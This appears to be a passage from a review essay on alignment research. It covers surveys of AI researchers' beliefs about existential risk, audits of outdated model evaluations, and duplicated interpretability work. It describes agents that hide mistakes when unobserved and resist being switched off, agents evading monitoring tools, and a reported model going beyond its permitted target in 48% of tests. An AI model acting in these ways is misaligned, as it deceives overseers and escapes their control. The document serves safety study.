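4. People can't easily check the work of a system that knows more than they do, so they may not notice that it has the wrong goal. Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise such systems anyway.
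5. A capable system with the wrong goal could therefore behave well until nobody was able to stop it, then take control for good.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) retells the standard example of the second step, in which an agent learned to play a video game where a coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The agent seemed to have learned to collect the coin, but putting the coin somewhere else showed that it had learned to move right. The third step applies even to a system that doesn't fear death. An agent that has to cut a factory's energy bill has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't cut the bill once it is off.

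*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cites Nick Bostrom, Joseph Carlsmith and Toby Ord among the people who have made the case well. A researcher can understand the argument perfectly and still not accept it. Someone who gives each of its five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five hold. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance gets about 3%, roughly a tenth as much.

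### What 111 experts said they knew

Most of the people Field invited to his survey had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of ERA, the Cambridge programme where he did the research. Of those who described their work, 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% did something else. These percentages are consistent with 86 people answering the question, of whom eight would be safety researchers.

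Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms on a five-point scale: "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". Four terms came from alignment and four from machine learning, and each set ranged from common to specialised. The percentages below combine "never heard of it" and "heard of it".

| Term | Meaning | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
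| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems whose work people can't easily check | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading to the same means | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Aiming AI at what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Methods for learning from data | 0% | 0% |
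| Logistic regression | A simple way to predict yes-or-no outcomes | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent which variables depend directly on which others | 41% | 44% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but this doesn't match his results. In the results, 21% knew it "well" or "a fair amount" and 63% had at most heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of it, and the true share is probably higher, since "heard of it" was one of the answers counted in the 63%. The 21% is closer to the share who might be able to explain the idea, although Field didn't ask anyone to explain it.

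A person can also know an idea without knowing its name. Of these experts, 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, though most of them had presumably done it many times. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. Some researchers don't know even very common jargon. In an informal poll of 38 people at NeurIPS, described in the blog post *My hobby*, only 63% knew that AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that can do most of what people can.

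The level of concern researchers report also depends on the wording. Ananya Karanam of University College London writes that in another survey, 3% of researchers were concerned about existential risk, but a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI.

Field sorts his respondents' beliefs into two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that warnings of catastrophe are overstated, and that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to have a drive to preserve itself and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

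The groups disagree less about self-preservation than this suggests. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.71 on whether such drives will emerge, and academics averaged 3.35. On whether people can always switch the system off, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. Many academics apparently accept something like the third step but don't think it would stop people from switching the system off.

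The safety researchers knew slightly less about machine learning, particularly difficult terms such as Markov random fields. There were only about eight safety researchers, so one or two different answers could have changed this result. Someone who studies language models can also work for years without needing a Markov random field.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Respondents who knew the alignment terms tended to worry more, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. The link is fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23²).

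The difference looks larger for scalable oversight. Among respondents who knew the term, 15% thought that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. However, the group who knew the term had only about 20 to 25 people, and it probably included most of the safety researchers, none of whom agreed. Without them, the 15% would rise to a little over 20%. That is still well below 41%, but only three or four people in the group agreed.

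Lack of concern could also cause the unfamiliarity. A researcher who thinks AGI is a century off has little reason to read about its dangers, and 42% of Field's respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Others may have read the argument and rejected it.

Field's survey included an experiment that could have helped separate these explanations. He randomly assigned each person one of four short readings and asked for their opinions before and after. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Joy's essay was mostly about other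 technologies, and five minutes isn't long to absorb five steps. Some readers also had specific objections. One complained that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, an objection that more familiarity with the terms wouldn't resolve.

### Gates's interviews in 2022

In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences. Gates explained the alignment problem and instrumental convergence in plain language and asked what the researchers thought, so they could respond without knowing the terms.

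Shermohammed and Gates (2023) report in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* that 76% of the machine learning researchers interviewed had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. The interviewees were split on whether the arguments for risk were valid. Even among those who had never heard of alignment, a little over half accepted the argument about it at some point in the conversation, compared with a little under two thirds of those who had heard of it.

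Those who disagreed usually objected to particular steps. They objected to the second because they thought developers wouldn't choose such a badly designed objective, or would solve alignment in the normal course of building the systems. They objected to the fourth because they expected testing and human oversight to catch problems before release. The 22% who thought humanity would never build AGI rejected the first step. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates concludes that expecting AGI is almost a prerequisite for worrying about it, whereas having heard of safety or alignment predicts sympathy only weakly. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more sympathetic, although Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests.

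Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 people who answered a follow-up email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had changed. There was no comparison group, and some people may have answered favorably out of politeness after talking with the interviewer for an hour.

### The Harvard talk in 2026

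*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

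| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. People who knew the argument less well changed their estimates more after the talk, which fits the idea that some people have little concern because they have never heard it. But familiarity didn't predict people's estimates before the talk. If ignorance were the main reason for low concern, those less familiar with the argument should have started with lower estimates.

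The "experts" had rated their own exposure to the argument and weren't necessarily AI researchers. Only 8 of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers of any kind. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its median estimate beforehand was about 50%, compared with 5% for a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The audience's response may therefore be a poor guide to how a typical NeurIPS author would react. Soares is also one of the two people who analysed the talk's effects.

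After an hour, people who had known a little gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but nobody checked whether they could now explain instrumental convergence or the best objection to it.

### Experts who know the argument and disagree

Some critics know the argument well. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites a 2022 paper by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that the standard case uses "intelligence" in two different senses. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine learning researcher Tim van Erven regrets taking part in a survey about AI risk because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The five steps are an attempt to specify how, but he might still find them too vague.

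More recent interviews also show disagreement among people who have thought about the subject. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, in August and September 2025. They asked about AI systems that take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement, defining the main terms as they came up. Twenty of the 25 counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at the leading companies did. Seven interviewees came from a search for papers on the topic, including critical ones, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain all the disagreement.

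The interviewees worried most often about the concentration of power and rapid progress made in secret, neither of which requires an AI system with the wrong goal. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether, when the more basic danger is the power that such systems would give to anyone. A researcher may therefore be very worried about AI and still not need the term "instrumental convergence".

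Unfamiliarity with the case for risk probably explains some of the low concern among researchers, especially those who have never considered the question, but the evidence that it explains most of that low concern is poor. Newcomers who are already worried can also be unfamiliar with the case, which matters because it affects how they should design experiments.

### How an expert's safety project can go wrong

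Suppose a machine learning researcher wants an AI agent that processes invoices to admit its mistakes. A clerk normally reviews the agent's work. The researcher collects 10,000 cases in which the agent made a mistake, uses 9,000 to reward it for admitting the mistake, and keeps 1,000 for testing. The agent admits its mistake in 99% of the test cases. By the usual standards of machine learning, this is a careful experiment with an excellent result.

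However, the agent may have learned to admit only the mistakes that somebody would find anyway. If the clerk was away in 1% of cases, only about ten test cases can distinguish this from honesty, and an agent that hid its mistake in all ten would still score 99%. Levine explains that, in general, a test drawn from the same source as the training data can't distinguish between two mechanisms that behave alike on that data.

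Machine learning researchers know that systems can fail on unfamiliar inputs, such as a self-driving car's first snowstorm, but they often treat these failures as bad luck. Collecting a wider range of invoices is the natural remedy for such failures, but it may not fix the problem in the third step of the argument. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to work out whether anyone is checking and to behave well when they are, so another 10,000 invoices won't help if the clerk checks them all.

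A researcher who knew the argument would add cases in which the agent has good reason to think nobody will look, and would secretly record what it does. If the agent admits its mistake in every one of 300 such cases, the researcher can be about 95% confident that it hides fewer than 1% of its mistakes in cases like those. A capable agent might still suspect that the clerk's absence was a test.

The fourth step matters when the work gets harder. A clerk who can check an invoice probably can't check a program of 50,000 lines. If the researcher keeps using a person's approval as the reward, the agent may learn to produce work that looks right, whether or not it is. A researcher who believes that people can always switch off an AI, as 35% of Field's respondents did, might give the agent permission to edit the software that shuts it down.

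Mentors often complain about a separate problem, projects with no threat model at all. Nielsen also worries that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities. The invoice project could do this in a small way, since a company will give more responsibility to an agent that seems honest.

### An invitation to mathematicians

Gates discussed working on alignment with 55 researchers, and only 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 first wanted to learn more, or needed a specific research question or some other incentive. Others said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Shermohammed and Gates recommend offering researchers concrete technical problems that suit their existing skills.

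Levine's paper, dated September 2026, does this for mathematicians. It sorts safety problems by mathematical field, so that a logician can start with cooperation between programs and a geometer with how neural networks generalise. For each field, it includes at least one open problem for people with no experience in AI safety. It also has a short glossary of machine learning terms and lists ways into the field, including ARENA and MATS.

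One of the problems is a one-dimensional version of the coin game. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, the rules "move right" and "go to the coin" both fit the training data perfectly. Suppose instead that the coin appears at a random position in a small fraction ε of training games. The problem is to find the probability that a trained network still moves right when the coin is on its left, as a function of ε, the size of the network and how the network represents its input. For the simplest, linear rules, mathematicians know that the representation determines the outcome and the network's random starting values make no difference. In September the problem was still open for networks with as few as two hidden units, even with ε set to zero.

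Levine explains why the work matters but spends little time on the five-step argument. He writes most about gradual disempowerment, in which competition pushes people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems they don't understand, until companies and governments no longer depend on humans. For a fuller account of the risks, he refers readers to an exposition by Xiaoyu He. Keeping the argument brief probably makes the invitation easier to accept, since readers don't have to agree about rogue AI before starting on a theorem, but it also means a mathematician could solve the coin problem without ever hearing of instrumental convergence.

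That matters more now that AI systems can do much of the mathematics. Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of open problems for Levine in one night. When he had GPT-5.6 Sol check them, it also found a gap in the published proof of a theorem about cooperating programs. Mathematicians may therefore contribute more by judging which problems are worth solving. For the coin game, they would ask whether the answer would still hold for an agent that knew when it was being tested.

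## Audits of published studies: beliefs about AI systems that have gone out of date

A newcomer can know the case for risk well and still be wrong about today's AI systems, because much of what they have read describes older ones. This can happen even when the sources were accurate when written and the newcomer understood them correctly.

Suppose that in October 2024 some researchers test whether a language model can find security flaws in code. They have 5,000 programs to test, so they choose a cheap model, and it misses most of the flaws. They publish the paper in a journal six months later, concluding in the abstract that "AI" cannot yet find such flaws reliably. In October 2026, a newcomer reads the paper for a course and plans a project on the assumption that an AI agent won't find a way out of the software that confines it. By then GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity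 benchmark, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The experiment may have been sound, but it is two years old and tested a model that wasn't the best available even in 2024.

### How far published tests lag behind

In *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor measured the early part of this delay. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" and "Claude", and found 112,303 records dated between January 2022 and April 2026. They then had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and keep the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. They checked its labels against 231 papers they had coded themselves. They estimate that their search caught about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas where they looked for missing ones.

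To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Epoch sets GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, at 150. For each paper:

gap = score of the best model available at the time − score of the model tested

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142, so a paper that tested it just after GPT-5 came out would have a gap of at least 8 points. If a paper tested several models, the audit used the one with the highest score.

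Among the 12,668 papers whose model had a score, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so the gap equals roughly ten months of progress. About 17% of the papers tested the best model available.

The gap keeps growing after the test. At 12.5 points a year, a paper that starts 10.45 points behind is about 17 points behind when it is published six months later, and about 35 points behind after another eighteen months on a reading list. In this example, time on the reading list adds more to the gap than the researchers' choice of model.

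The ten-month figure is uncertain because it depends on assumptions about test dates and model versions. Most papers don't say when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. With no delay, the median gap rises to 14.84 points, and with a delay of a year, it falls to 3.83. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median was 3.52 points, or three to four months of progress. Researchers who report the date may take more care over which model they test, so that figure could be too low for other papers. Many papers say only "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the assumed version depends on the date instead, the median falls to 9.01.

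The lag also differs by field, from a median of 3.09 points for scientific reasoning to 12.63 for education. A newcomer who mostly reads technical papers may therefore encounter a smaller lag than a teacher would.

Readers could correct for the lag if papers reported what they tested and when, but only 18.4% of those with readable full text gave a test date. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering, and switching it off can make a model look much weaker. Among papers that tested such models, 21.2% stated in the full text whether the mode was on, and 2.2% did so in the abstract. Of all abstracts, 52.5% drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested, and this has become more common over time.

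Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers with negative conclusions tested worse models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference. Reports of old failures are still more likely to mislead than reports of old successes, because newer models can usually do what older ones could, and the next release may succeed where older models failed.

### Evidence that ages slowly

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) covers 40 studies that appeared in the year to July 2026 and measures how long the newest model in each had been public. The median was 281 days, or about nine months. It was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. But the newest models tested in three preprints that appeared on the same day in July 2026 were about 455 to 722 days old.

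In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the models tested had a successor by the time the study appeared. Only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor, and only seven identified the exact version of a model.

The two audits' similar figures, nine months and ten months, measure different things. Iacono's figure is the age of a model at publication, while Gringras and Salahshoor's is a difference in capability at the time of the test. Iacono chose the 40 studies for variety, coded them alone and finished the paper in two days with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, so that audit's numbers can't show what is typical.

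The audit's more useful warning is that old evidence is not always obsolete. Iacono distinguishes the age of a model from the age of a claim. Claims about what AI can or cannot do, or which model is best, tend to go out of date quickly. For example, OpenAI reported scores of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5 on a test of fixing real software bugs, though the test setup also changed. Claims about refusals, speed and cost can go out of date whenever a company changes its product, even if the model keeps its name. Findings about people, such as how students come to trust an AI tutor, often last longer.

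Many alignment papers make several kinds of claims, and some go out of date sooner than others. Suppose a 2024 paper reports that a model hid its mistakes in 30% of trials, mostly when its instructions mentioned a deadline. The 30% figure is weak evidence about a current model. Deadlines might still have this effect, and a newcomer can test for it. The method of catching hidden mistakes could still be excellent. A newcomer who dismissed the whole paper because of its date would miss the parts they could use.

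Iacono's taxonomy of claims is a proposal, and nobody has checked how quickly each kind of claim actually goes out of date. Neither audit reran old experiments on new models, so neither shows how many published conclusions are now false.

### From papers to people

Both audits examined papers and did not survey newcomers, so it is an inference that a literature full of old tests gives newcomers false beliefs.

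There are reasons to doubt that newcomers to alignment get outdated beliefs from these papers. Most of the papers come from fields such as medicine, and many newcomers use current models every day. Someone who watched an AI agent fix their code this morning is unlikely to believe a claim in a 2024 abstract that it can't. But newcomers rely more on what they have read about abilities they seldom test, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or keep a secret through a long conversation. A simple test would be to ask newcomers to guess current models' scores on a dozen benchmarks, then compare their guesses with the latest results.

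### A dated example: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how efficiently the player does this compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports in its abstract that people can solve all of the games, while frontier systems scored below 1% "as of March 2026".

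| Date (2026) | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models | | Under 1% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | Standard | 38.6% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Adapted | 98.6% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November score comes from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, so the model can reuse earlier work.

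A newcomer who read the abstract in spring might still believe in December that AI can't handle unfamiliar environments. They might then propose leaving a company's monitoring tools undocumented so that an AI agent can't work out how to get around them. The benchmark gave this plan some support in March but no longer did by September, although success at small games doesn't prove that an agent could defeat a real monitoring system.

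The abstract dates its claim, but the newcomer remembered only the claim. The problem would have been worse for a journal article. If one had cited the March result at submission and taken the 180 days to publish that Gringras and Salahshoor assume, it would have come out in the same month as GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7%.

The date alone isn't enough to interpret a score, either. On one day in September, a reader could have seen 38.6% or 98.6% for the same model, depending on its effort setting and how much of its earlier reasoning it could keep. Both numbers are correct, but the lower one would be a poor basis for claiming that an agent can't do something, because somebody else may run the same model in a better setup.

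Beliefs about how well models behave can go out of date just as fast. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model and said it understood users' intentions much better. In November, however, Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra found it extremely hard to work out what users wanted and seemed "pretty misaligned", which would have surprised a newcomer who had concluded that this kind of problem was fading. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra also scored four times as high as the previous best on the alignment part of one benchmark, partly because it asked permission before acting. The claim that newer models are better aligned is therefore too vague to rely on, even for a few months.

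### Research directions that have lost favour

Neel Nanda gives more direct evidence about newcomers in his guide, where he writes that people who have followed mechanistic interpretability from a distance are often quite out of date when they arrive. They start working on a line of research that is popular in the literature without realising that many researchers have moved on. He calls these lines of research fads and names three.

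One is the study of toy models, very small networks that researchers train on tasks such as arithmetic. Nanda did well-known work of this kind himself. He thinks this research has shown that such networks can sometimes be understood, but he also thinks they are too artificial for more detailed findings to carry over to real language models.

Nanda also thinks the search for circuits has become less useful. A circuit is the part of a model that does a particular job, such as working out that the next word in "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". Researchers found circuits by changing parts of the model and watching how its answers changed. Once they had found one, there was often no obvious next step, because its parts did several jobs at once and the simple explanations left too much out. Nanda still recommends learning the techniques, but a newcomer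 who finds another circuit now has to use it to learn something less obvious about the model.

The third and most disputed example is small improvements to sparse autoencoders. These are extra networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero number stands for a recognisable concept. Nanda thought it made sense to try sparse autoencoders on everything when it seemed they might transform the field, and he worked on several such papers. By September 2025 he no longer expected a transformation. According to the summary of his interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, sparse autoencoders were the field's biggest bet and fell short of early expectations, and simpler probes sometimes did better. Nanda still recommends sparse autoencoders to people who don't know in advance what they are looking for, but he objects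 to projects whose only motivation is to try them on something new.

All this reflects a larger change in Nanda's views. He used to be excited about reverse engineering a whole model into something people could understand, but now considers that goal basically doomed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes how his team moved towards problems on today's models where they can test whether a method helps. A newcomer who learned the field from his earlier work could arrive with ambitions he has since given up.

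His guide also lists newer subjects that people may have missed. Researchers can now give a model a hidden goal, then test whether their methods uncover it. They can use AI agents for some interpretability work. Because frontier models now reason at length before answering, researchers can also study that reasoning, for instance by deleting a sentence and letting the model continue from there.

The list of fads is one person's judgement, and Nanda says he may be wrong about any of them. He runs an influential team, so a direction could also look dead partly because people like him have left it. Someone with good grounds to think that sparse autoencoders failed for a fixable reason might do well to work on them, especially with less competition. Nanda worries about newcomers who, unlike that person, don't know why others left.

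*How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* is fifteen months old, and Nanda warned in it that he expected his section on using language models to go out of date fast. The guide recommends Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its claim that language models struggle to beat experts now needs rechecking. His reasons for leaving toy models should last longer, since they don't depend on which model is currently best.

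### Theory from before language models

Much alignment theory predates today's AI systems. Writers in the 2000s and early 2010s often imagined an AI system as an agent with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, and asked what would happen if a powerful agent acted on the wrong function. Newcomers who begin with this work may apply its picture of AI to language models. Some of its claims depend on how developers build a system, while others apply much more widely.

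| Claim | Depends on how systems are built? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers must write human values into the system | Yes | Developers now train models on text, examples and ratings |
| The system will misread simple requests because it lacks common sense | Yes | Language models usually know what people mean, though they may not act on it |
| The system has one fixed goal | Yes | A language model's behaviour can change greatly with its instructions |
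| People can't see the system's reasoning | Partly | Many models reason in words, but the words may leave out what decided the answer |
| Different goals can fit the same training record | No | This can happen to any system that learns from limited examples |
| Being switched off gets in the way of most goals | No | It follows from what the goals require, but a system may not act on it |

Many of the older writers were reasoning about a range of possible designs, and a future developer might choose a different design, so the "yes" answers don't mean that these writers were foolish. Even the claim about misread requests may need to be rechecked after Mowshowitz's complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra.

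Beliefs can also go out of date in the opposite direction. Someone who followed the first chatbots closely might have decided that language models only predict text and have nothing like a goal, so the older theory about agents is irrelevant. Since then, developers have trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks, and given them tools for long pieces of work. These systems resemble the agents in the older theory more than the chatbots did, though nobody has shown that they pursue a single goal.

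Theorists have a reasonable defence. They want to understand systems much more capable than today's, and nobody knows how developers will build those. A theory of current language models could go out of date as quickly as a benchmark score, while a theorem about any agent that meets certain conditions stays true. If one weak model accepts being switched off, that is also no evidence against a claim about very capable agents with long-term goals.

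The defence works better for a theory with stated conditions. Suppose someone proves that an agent will accept correction if it is uncertain about its own utility function in a particular way. The proof remains valid as AI systems change. But if the next powerful system is a trained network with no explicit utility function, someone has to show that the network behaves like the agent in the proof, or find a way to train it to. That step may be the hardest part of the work. Experiments on current models can help, provided the newcomer avoids the projection problem of treating every odd chatbot answer as an early sign of superintelligence.

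Neither audit covers theory, and no comparable study counts the newcomers who rely on old frameworks without noticing the assumptions behind them. Newcomers can check their own reading by asking whether each argument would still hold for a large trained network, and what assumptions about the training it would require.

### Keeping beliefs current

The easiest habit to adopt is writing the model, date and setup beside any claim about what AI can do. "GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, standard setup, maximum effort, 62.7%" is much harder to misuse a year later than "AI scores about 60%". Iacono recommends similar wording in published papers, along with a note on any new models released before publication.

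If a paper doesn't give a test date, the reader can look up the model's release date, which limits how old the tests can be. Gringras and Salahshoor also provide an online tool that takes a paper's DOI and shows how far behind the frontier the model it tested was. A large gap is a reason to recheck the paper's claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

Rechecking a result can take less than an hour. Iacono suggests rerunning a small set of cases that are difficult, borderline or important for safety. Suppose a 2024 paper found that a model failed 80 of 100 questions. A newcomer picks 20 of the failures at random and gives them to a current model. If it answers 15 correctly, the old failure rate is no longer reliable. If it fails all 20, the newcomer can be about 95% confident that the model would fail at least 86% of similar questions.

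Some of the original failures may have been bad luck, so it is worth rerunning the old model too, if it is still available. The new model may also have seen the questions in training, and testing it on a few newly written ones would help rule that out.

Research directions are harder to check this way, because people often drop a direction without publishing a paper to say so. In a comment under his guide, Nanda recommends reading the key recent papers in each subfield. A newcomer can also ask someone in the field which directions they would have worked on two years ago but wouldn't now. Their reasons matter more than the list, since only some will apply to the newcomer's own project.

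Nobody can recheck everything they believe whenever a company releases a model, so it makes more sense to recheck the two or three claims that a project depends on, once before starting and again before writing up. The newcomer who planned to leave the monitoring tools undocumented would have needed to look up only one score.

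## Comparisons with earlier literature: known results found again

A newcomer who keeps up with the latest models can still miss a paper from 2016, and may then spend weeks rediscovering a known result, or publish it as new. Most of the evidence for this comes from mechanistic interpretability, where two groups studied the internals of language models for several years without reading much of each other's work.

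The older group came from natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, while the newer group came largely through AI safety. In *Mechanistic?*, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe how the newer group moved from image models to language models around 2021 without engaging with the people already working on them.

### How researchers find the same result twice

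One cause is that the same method can have several names. The experiment with the cooking request and the tax request used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists four other names for it: interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. Someone who searches for one name will miss papers that use only the others.

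The two groups also published in different places. Until mid-2023, according to *Mechanistic?*, the newer group shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Many language-processing researchers didn't know this community existed, so they could just as easily have repeated a result from LessWrong.

People who rarely work together have fewer chances to hear about each other's papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics. It covers a different divide and counts shared authorship rather than citations, but it shows how separate two groups can be while attending the same conferences.

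Newcomers learn a subfield from its own tutorials. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. For example, Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* explains lateral inhibition, in which one active neuron suppresses others, through a method from Anthropic's 2022 research, although a well-known image network had used a form of lateral inhibition in 2012.

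The advice to start experiments early can make this worse. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, objects to the advice he has often heard people in AI safety give juniors, which is to read less and dive into projects. Nanda tells beginners to skim many papers, but that helps only if some of them come from outside the subfield.

AI assistants may have added another way to rediscover known results without realizing it. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that language models repeat published ideas in new words without citing them, so a researcher may think the conversation produced something new. This claim about ideas is partly extrapolated from evidence that models reproduce text.

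### Two critiques and what followed

Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence that safety researchers had reinvented or renamed several existing lines of work. He discussed this series of blog posts on a podcast with Filan (2023). Some of his examples were close matches, but others were looser. For instance, he thought explaining a network as a program was much like program synthesis, the long-studied problem of getting computers to write programs.

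One reader replied that "reinvention" was far too strong a word for this. That seems right, because two groups can work on similar problems without repeating each other's results. Another reader thought reinvention was valuable in itself. Others welcomed the posts and said they saw the same habit in alignment work on causality and on learning human values.

*Mechanistic?* followed in October 2024. One of the complaints it collects comes from Yonatan Belinkov, a language-processing researcher, and concerns a paper that ignored roughly five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. But Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer group with making interpretability popular and want the two communities to work together.

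The groups have since moved closer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that the dispute led to a productive dialogue, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the field's history back to work from 1986. Casper and Nanda both co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). A newcomer today should therefore find the older work more easily than one in 2022.

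### Activation patching: 2020 and 2022

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe write that Nanda's popular guide credited activation patching to the paper that introduced ROME, a method for editing single facts in a language model. They trace the first use of activation patching on neural networks to two papers from 2020.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (April 2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied how a model continues "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find the parts responsible, they used activation patching. They kept the word "nurse" but set one component to the value it had taken for "man", then measured how far the ratio moved.

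The ROME paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), came 22 months later. Meng, Bau and colleagues gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the landmark's name. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the model's original activity one piece at a time. Restoring a single piece in layer 15, at the end of the name, recovered 8.7 points.

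Meng and colleagues cited Vig's paper for their basic technique, and Belinkov co-wrote both papers. Their new contributions were finding that that early location was important and using it to rewrite some of the model's weights so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris.

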